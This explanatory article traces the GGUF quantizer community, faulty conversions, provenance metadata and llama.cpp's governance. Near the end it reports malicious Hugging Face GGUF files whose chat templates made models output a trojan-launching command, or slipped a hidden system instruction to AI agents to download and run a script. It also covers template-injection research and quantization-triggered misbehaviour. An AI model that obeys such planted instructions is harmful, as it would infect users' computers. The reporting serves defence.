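TheBloke stopped uploading regularly at the end of January 2024. He was still posting GGUF files on 28 January, and the newest repositories on his Hugging Face profile were last updated on 31 January. They include GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF versions of a model called CapybaraHermes. He gives no reason on his profile for stopping.

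Metaverse Imagen's *'TheBloke' at Huggingface?* puts his total at 3,821 models, but the page is undated and calls him a model trainer, so the number is only a rough guide. The figure also overstates how many different models he published, because Hugging Face counts each repository as a model, and his versions of CapybaraHermes take up three. People kept using his files, especially the GGUF ones. At a later count, the GGUF version of CapybaraHermes had about 1,140 recent downloads, compared with 47 for GPTQ and 29 for AWQ.

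### The quantizers who followed

No single person replaced him, but bartowski came closest, by converting popular new models soon after their release. By September 2025 bartowski had 8,204 followers on Hugging Face, worked as a research engineer at the AI company Arcee, and was the official model curator for LM Studio, a desktop program for running models locally.

DeepSeek's release of its R1 reasoning models in January 2025 gives an idea of the demand. According to a post by fdaudens on Hugging Face, the eight original models were downloaded 540,000 times in the first week. In that time, other people made more than 550 new versions, which were downloaded about 2.5 million times. The most popular was bartowski's GGUF conversion of a 32-billion-weight model. LM Studio Community, an account that supplies models for LM Studio's users, also posted a GGUF version of that model. Its repository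 dates from 20 January 2025 and had 472,747 downloads by 13 August, according to a data set on Hugging Face.

mradermacher converts far more models, including many that hardly anyone uses. One of his repositories holds DeepSeek-V3, one of the largest open models of its time, and another holds something called paperclippetertodd3, according to his Hugging Face activity page. By January 2025 he had published 5,401 models. sin2piusc, in *Info*, a discussion on one of his pages, refused to believe that anyone would do this without being paid. mradermacher replied that most of the models were not requests and that he made no money from them: "Nobody did them for me, so I had to make them myself."

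In *chatbot i1 GGUF*, mradermacher thanks his company, nethype, for the use of its servers and a volunteer called nicoboss for access to a "private supercomputer", which let him make many more files with an importance matrix. The *chatbot i1 GGUF* repository had 24 downloads in a month.

TensorBlock, a company, also publishes in bulk, with 4,947 models on its profile. The ten most recent were all last updated on 20 August. One is a tiny model with random weights, which a software team made for internal testing and which is useless for chat. Another was converted from a version of Qwen3-1.7B that someone had already converted for Apple computers. TensorBlock probably runs a script over whatever appears on the site, so a large catalogue is weak evidence of how carefully anyone checked the files in it.

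Unsloth works on fewer models and puts more effort into each, using its own Dynamic method to choose the quantization types. It also publishes NVFP4 models and other 4-bit versions that are not in GGUF. In August 2026, Constellation Research quoted a Hugging Face report that ranked Unsloth third, behind Qwen and Google, as a source of derivatives. Derivatives are models made from existing ones, for instance by quantizing or further training them. Many people evidently start from Unsloth's copy of a model instead of the developer's original.

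The llama.cpp project has an account of its own, ggml-org, which publishes GGUF versions of selected models.

Hugging Face (2026), in its spring report on open-source AI, says that individuals and small groups who quantize, adapt and redistribute models now steer much of what typical users can run. Independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to figures the report takes from *Economies of Open Intelligence*, in which Longpre and colleagues analysed 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. That share includes developers who train and fine-tune models, so the quantizers' own share must be below 39%.

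### Developers' own GGUF files

Developers were slow to offer small GGUF files themselves. Google included a GGUF file with its first Gemma models in early 2024, but at 32 bits per weight, making it twice the size of a normal 16-bit release. In *Add quantized GGUFs?*, MoonRide asked for 16-bit and quantized versions so that users would not have to download "this F32 monster" and quantize it themselves. MoonRide soon found some at ggml-org but still wanted them from the original source, tested after conversion. In reply, MoonRide was promised smaller files next time.

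By 2026 several developers were doing what MoonRide had asked. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) reports that Tencent released its 299-billion-weight Hy3 model on 2 July and published official GGUF versions within eleven days. Official GGUF versions can be downloaded more often than the original models. The official GGUF repository for Ornith-1.0-35B, a coding model from DeepReinforce, had 1.79 million downloads in 30 days, compared with 1.14 million for the original.

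Liquid AI, which makes small models for phones and laptops, has gone furthest in publishing official GGUF versions of its models. In November 2026, its *Liquid Foundation Models* listed 28 open-weight models, each with an official GGUF repository. Most of the text and vision models come in seven versions, from Q4_0 to 16 bits.

Volunteers convert Liquid AI's models even though the company publishes its own GGUF versions. For example, bartowski's *LiquidAI_LFM2.5-2.6B-GGUF* contains the same model as Liquid AI's official *LFM2.5-2.6B-GGUF*. Volunteers can add smaller sizes, since Liquid AI's usual range stops at 4 bits and mradermacher's goes down to 1 bit.

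### Does every open model get a GGUF version?

Nearly every well-known open language model has a GGUF version, and users usually have to choose among several. This is probably not true of all models on Hugging Face, which had more than 2 million public models by the end of 2025. mradermacher and TensorBlock had published only about 5,000 each at the counts above. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the 2 million include image generators, classifiers and the GGUF conversions themselves. About half of the 2 million have also been downloaded fewer than 200 times each, so most of the models without a GGUF version probably have few users.

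When llama.cpp does not support a model's architecture, a quantizer has to wait until a programmer adds it to the conversion script and the inference code. Programs built on llama.cpp may take longer to add support. For example, Liquid AI's mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, need version 0.17.1-rc0 or later of Ollama, another program that runs GGUF files. An older version could fail to run them even if the file was good.

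### Faulty conversions

A conversion can also finish without an error and still produce a bad file. MoonRide found several GGUF models with tokenizer problems and blamed quantizers for leaving out the file `added_tokens.json`. A reply disputed this, saying that the file was obsolete and that developers included it only for older software.

A missing token can seriously impair a model. Suppose a chat model has learned that one special token marks the end of the user's message. If that token is not in the GGUF vocabulary, the program splits its text into several ordinary tokens, and the model never receives the signal it learned. The weights may be fine, and a perplexity test on Wikipedia articles could easily miss the fault because the articles contain no chat markers.

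Developers can make such mistakes with their own models. In *Quantized version temporarily unavailable*, jonabur explained that LumiOpen, a group that develops open models, had withdrawn its quantized version because of performance problems. llama.cpp turned out not to support the model's tokenizer. LumiOpen wrote the missing code, Gerganov approved it, and the group uploaded a new version after further testing. Several users asked for progress reports in the meantime.

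A good file can also stop working when llama.cpp changes. In December 2024, bartowski (2024) warned in *Old mixtral model quants may be broken!* that a rewrite of llama.cpp's loading code had ended support for some older files of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model. Those files stored each expert's weights as separate tensors. bartowski had already remade one such model and offered to remake others if users posted links. TheBloke had stopped uploading almost a year earlier, so people with old files needed another volunteer to remake them.

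In all these cases someone had to notice the problem and report it, usually in a repository's discussion section. Uploading a corrected file does not change the copies people have already downloaded.

### Who made a file, and from what?

A model card can begin with labelled fields. `base_model` names the model the uploader started from, and `quantized_by` names the quantizer. Hugging Face uses `base_model` to link related models. For instance, its 2024 data set *gguf stats* shows a GGUF version of the image generator FLUX.1-dev tagged as a quantized version of the original.

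Both fields are optional, and uploaders fill them in themselves. For LLaMA 65B, TheBloke entered the address of Meta's blog post as the base model, and Hugging Face showed an error because it expected the name of a model on its site. This check tests the form of the entry, so it would not catch an uploader who named a real model but had used different weights.

The GGUF file has its own optional keys for the same information, including `general.quantized_by`, but many files lack them. Ollama's page for one 17 GB Llama file shows neither a quantizer nor a base model, though it does show where the importance matrix's sample text was stored on the maker's computer. Even when the keys are present, they don't prove the file's origin, because llama.cpp's quantization tool lets users change any metadata value.

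Missing and inconsistent labels also make it hard to count a model's derivatives. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag.

TheBloke's upload notes were more useful for checking his conversions. On 28 January 2024, TheBloke (2024) recorded the exact version of llama.cpp used to make each file. Anyone with the original weights can install that version, repeat the conversion and compare the result with his.

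## How GGUF became the standard for local models, and the risks of downloading it

On 26 November 2026, Hugging Face hosted 226,310 repositories of GGUF models, about 7% of its 3.27 million public model repositories. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) takes these figures from a security scan of the whole site. In January, Pillar Security's *from discovery to large scale validation* had put the number of quantized models there at more than 180,000, roughly 88% of them GGUF, or about 158,000. The two counts aren't exactly comparable because GGUF files can also hold unquantized weights, but the number of GGUF models was clearly still growing fast.

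### One file for many programs

Ollama, LM Studio, Jan, GPT4All and koboldcpp, which let people run models on their own computers, all read GGUF, mostly with llama.cpp's code. A quantizer could therefore reach the users of all these programs by uploading one GGUF file, which was a good reason to choose GGUF over a format with fewer users. As more GGUF files became available, developers of new programs had a reason to support the format too, because their users would have thousands of models to choose from on the first day.

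llama.cpp also saved those developers a great deal of work. Mozilla.ai's llamafile, for example, can combine a model's weights and the code to run them in one executable file. According to *llamafile Reloaded*, its developers rebuilt version 0.10.0 from the ground up, starting from llama.cpp, so that they could keep pace more easily with the software it depends on.

The Kaitchup's *Lessons from GGUF Evaluations*, an article in a newsletter about running models cheaply, describes a race to publish the first GGUF version of each new model. Many people download those first versions, and programs that use GGUF then promote them. Publishers therefore have little incentive to run slow and expensive benchmarks before uploading, and a faulty conversion can reach many users before anyone tests it.

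Hugging Face made the files easier to find and run. Visitors can limit a search to GGUF models and view a file's metadata and list of tensors before downloading it. Model pages also provide commands that users can copy to run the model. For Unsloth's version of Qwen3.5-9B, Hugging Face gives `llama serve -hf unsloth/Qwen3.5-9B-GGUF:UD-Q4_K_XL`, which downloads the quantized version specified after the colon and starts a local server. TheStageAI's *Qwen3.5 9B GGUF*, another conversion of the same model, has commands for Docker Model Runner and Lemonade, two other programs that run local models.

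Debian's copy of the llama.cpp README lists two further additions, an online editor for GGUF metadata and GGUF support in Inference Endpoints. Inference Endpoints is Hugging Face's service for renting servers to people who don't want to run a model on their own machine.

### From ggml.ai to llama.cpp 1.0.0

ggml.ai, the company that Gerganov founded to develop ggml and llama.cpp, joined Hugging Face on 20 February 2026. Under the announced terms, Gerganov's team would go on working full time on the two projects and keep control of their technical direction. Hugging Face would provide long-term resources, and the code would remain open source. One aim was to bring new models to llama.cpp more easily from Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library, in which developers often publish the first working code for a model.

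Transformers had been able to load GGUF files since 2024, but only by expanding the weights to full size. The 4.9 GB Q4_K_M file of Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, would expand to about 16 GB in memory, so the user saved download time but no memory. In September 2026 Transformers began to run GGUF weights in compressed form, at first only for Qwen3.5 models on Apple's own chips.

On 13 November the team released version 1.0.0 of llama.cpp, announced in ggml-org's *llama.cpp v1.0.0* (2026). By then the program supported more than 150 variants of model architecture. According to EconoTimes' *Hugging Face team releases llama.cpp with firmer version rules* (2026), the developers promised with the release to raise the first number in the version of llama.cpp or ggml whenever an update is incompatible with programs that use the library. The promise covers both the functions that programmers call in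 their source code and the compiled interface, which determines whether an existing program can use a newer copy of the library without being recompiled.

In that account, the promise doesn't mention GGUF files. If the developers withdrew a quantization type, as they did with Q4_0_4_4, some model files could stop working even if every function kept its name and arguments. Users couldn't detect the problem from GGUF's own version number, because it covers only the file's structure.

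Version 1.1.0 came out on 26 November. It deprecated `llama_batch`, the old interface for passing tokens to a model, according to *llama.cpp v1.1.0リリース* (2026), an article on the Japanese site Local Model Watch. Deprecation is a warning of later removal, so the change did not break the new promise. The developers also reorganized some options for speculative decoding, in which a fast method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them, but existing GGUF files still worked with the old option.

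The same release made it easier to choose a mixture of quantization types. People quantizing a model can now set a target file size or an average number of bits per weight, and llama.cpp's tool estimates the error in each tensor and picks the types that fit the target with the least error. Before that, they had to use a standard recipe such as Q4_K_M or work out a better one, as Unsloth does.

### The library and the website under one owner

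The February move worried some people because one company would employ llama.cpp's main developers and run the site where most users get their files. The company could, for instance, favour its own site in llama.cpp's download commands and make other sources harder to use. The team replied that it kept its autonomy and that the licence stayed open.

llama.cpp's MIT licence is a better safeguard than autonomy within a company, which lasts only as long as the company allows it. The licence lets anyone copy the code, change it and publish the result. But a group that started a separate project with the code would still need paid maintainers and somewhere to host the models. The GGUF repositories in the November scan held 2.56 petabytes of weights, which few volunteers could afford to host.

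Control became a bigger question in September, when Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Nvidia sells AI chips, and much of llama.cpp's appeal is that it also runs well on other companies' hardware. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would remain an open platform and that developers would not need Nvidia's chips to use it. The US Justice Department has asked how the deal could affect rivals in AI, according to a Reuters report that EconoTimes cites.

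AMD, Qualcomm, Arm, IBM and Intel provide hardware support for llama.cpp alongside Nvidia. If their chips began to fall behind there for no technical reason, their engineers would probably be among the first to notice, and they could publish their own version of llama.cpp.

### Where other formats are more common

GGUF is the usual format for running language models on personal computers, but most developers still release their weights as safetensors files, from which quantizers make the GGUF versions. Converting GGUF back to safetensors is harder. The Kaitchup tried it several times and found it error-prone, because it requires reconstructing the files that Transformers expects.

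On Macs, GGUF models compete with models made for MLX, Apple's machine learning library for its own chips. One example is mlx-community's *Qwen3.5 9B OptiQ 4bit*, which, like Q4_K_M, stores some weights at higher precision than others. LM Studio can run both formats, so a Mac user can try both versions of a model in one program.

Large servers mostly use other quantized formats because they handle many users at once. A personal computer rereads the weights for each token of one person's text, but a server with hundreds of users can read them once and apply them to many requests together. The server's speed then depends more on arithmetic, so unpacking K-quants slows it down more. Recent Nvidia GPUs can calculate directly with NVFP4 numbers, which avoids much of that work.

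The Kaitchup newsletter reports that llama.cpp's server handles hundreds of simultaneous prompts much more slowly than vLLM, a program for serving models to many users. vLLM can also open GGUF files, but the newsletter calls this support experimental and its performance poor. ggml-org describes llama.cpp as suitable for hardware up to "high-end enterprise servers", but running well on such a machine for one user is much easier than serving several hundred.

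### The malicious files of November 2026

On 27 November 2026, Düzgün reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) that attackers had used GGUF files to distribute malware. These files can seem safe to open because they consist mostly of numbers. Düzgün had scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face the day before. According to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), the scan fetched only the beginning and end of each GGUF file and examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. After Düzgün excluded research samples by hand, five malicious repositories from two accounts remained.

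Both accounts had altered the chat templates in their files to add instructions that the model received but the user never saw in the chat window.

One account, Mir2k, published two models on 22 and 24 November. Each file had a Windows trojan after the last tensor, where llama.cpp doesn't read, so the trojan did nothing by itself. On 26 November Mir2k changed the templates to make the models begin every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran that command would start the trojan, which could steal passwords saved in a browser and record keystrokes. Mir2k also created 12 empty repositories with names such as Qwen4-27B, possibly to prepare for later attacks.

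The other account, timdedid, published three copies of a small Qwen3 model. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction that told an AI agent to download and run a script. This could work only on an agent with permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

The "2400+ Victims" in Düzgün's title are 2,428 downloads, and Düzgün acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. A person who downloaded one of the models was harmed only if they or their agent also ran the command. Anyone who got a Mir2k file before 26 November had the trojan on disk but an ordinary template, so the model's output would not have prompted them to start it. The attackers could have reached far fewer than 2,428 computers.

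KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article on a German site, confirmed part of the report. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but one of timdedid's files was still available from Ollama's own library, where its page showed 173 downloads. Without downloading the model, KIberblick verified that it was the same file by matching its SHA-256 value, a kind of digital fingerprint, to the one in Düzgün's report. The match doesn't test Düzgün's account of what the trojan can do, and Local Model Watch still marked the report as unconfirmed because Hugging Face had not commented on it.

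The llama.cpp project is not known to have responded. It could refuse files with data after the last tensor, as the safetensors loader already does. This would block Mir2k's hiding place but not timdedid's attack, which needed only a template. Models in safetensors format come with the same kind of template in a separate file. Users can avoid a bad template by supplying their own with llama.cpp's `--chat-template-file` option. Düzgün also published a tool, gguf-radar, that looks for suspicious templates and hidden data and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights.

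Pillar Security had already demonstrated the attack on templates in July 2025, and later tested it on 18 models and four inference programs. It points out that anyone who reads a template can spot the added instructions, but that people don't yet treat templates as code that needs a security check. That seems right, and it suggests that Hugging Face is in the best position to act, because it can compare a quantizer's template with the original developer's once, instead of leaving thousands of users to do so. Some differences would be harmless, since quantizers also correct mistakes in templates, but a person could review those.

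### Flaws in the programs that open GGUF files

A file can also exploit a mistake in the program that reads it. llama.cpp is written in C and C++, which do not automatically stop a program from writing outside the memory it has reserved. Suppose a program reserves 64 bytes for each metadata pair, and a file gives the number of pairs as 2⁵⁸ + 1. The total should be 2⁶⁴ + 64 bytes, but a 64-bit integer can't hold that, so it wraps around to 64. The program then reserves space for one pair and writes the rest over whatever comes next in memory, which may let an attacker take control.

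Researchers at Databricks reported several flaws of this kind in ggml's GGUF code in January 2024, and the maintainers merged fixes within about a week. But many programs include their own copy of llama.cpp, so their users remain exposed until the developers update that copy and the users install the new version.

Chat templates pose a different risk because they are programs. C++ inference programs run them in a restricted engine, and Düzgün says the usual attacks can't reach the operating system from there. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101* warns against running templates without such a sandbox. The Python library llama-cpp-python did so until its maintainer fixed the flaw in May 2024.

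Even if the program is safe and the chat template is clean, the weights can still cause harm. *Mind the Gap* showed in 2025 that a model can behave well at full precision and badly once quantized, so a company that depends on a quantized model has to test the quantized version. Repeating the conversion and getting an identical file would not rule out the problem.

### Copies that nobody can recall

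Hugging Face can disable a repository, but KIberblick warns that people who have already downloaded a model keep the file. llama.cpp can open it without an internet connection or the publisher's permission. Someone who publishes a quantized model cannot correct or withdraw it for all its users at once, as the company behind an online chatbot can.

A main attraction of local models is that users can keep their prompts on their own computers and pay no fee per token, and no provider can change or withdraw the model. For someone who works with medical records or confidential contracts, running a model locally may be the only acceptable way to use one. These benefits depend on the file being free of malware, since a trojan that steals passwords is worse for privacy than most online services.

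Nobody can recall models without safety training either. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" in July 2026. That is about 0.2% of the models on the site. The count covers all formats, so the number of GGUF models is unknown. It also relies on uploaders' tags and may include many versions of the same model. At least four of the five malicious repositories advertised such models, so the attackers apparently expected people to look for them.

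Views differ on how much harm these models do. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool that removes safety training, told Stokel-Walker that the result is just a model that answers questions. Such models have legitimate uses, including malware research, but the questions they will answer are becoming more dangerous. In September Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and, in a separate test, complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were gone.

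Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed for unauthorized access or malicious code, but a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for either. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but objects to making such models available to everyone. This is a good argument for takedowns, which make new copies harder to get even though they can't remove existing ones. So far Hugging Face has applied its policy unevenly. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that the publisher had marketed for cyberattacks. In November the same publisher still offered another version without safeguards to anyone who accepted its conditions.
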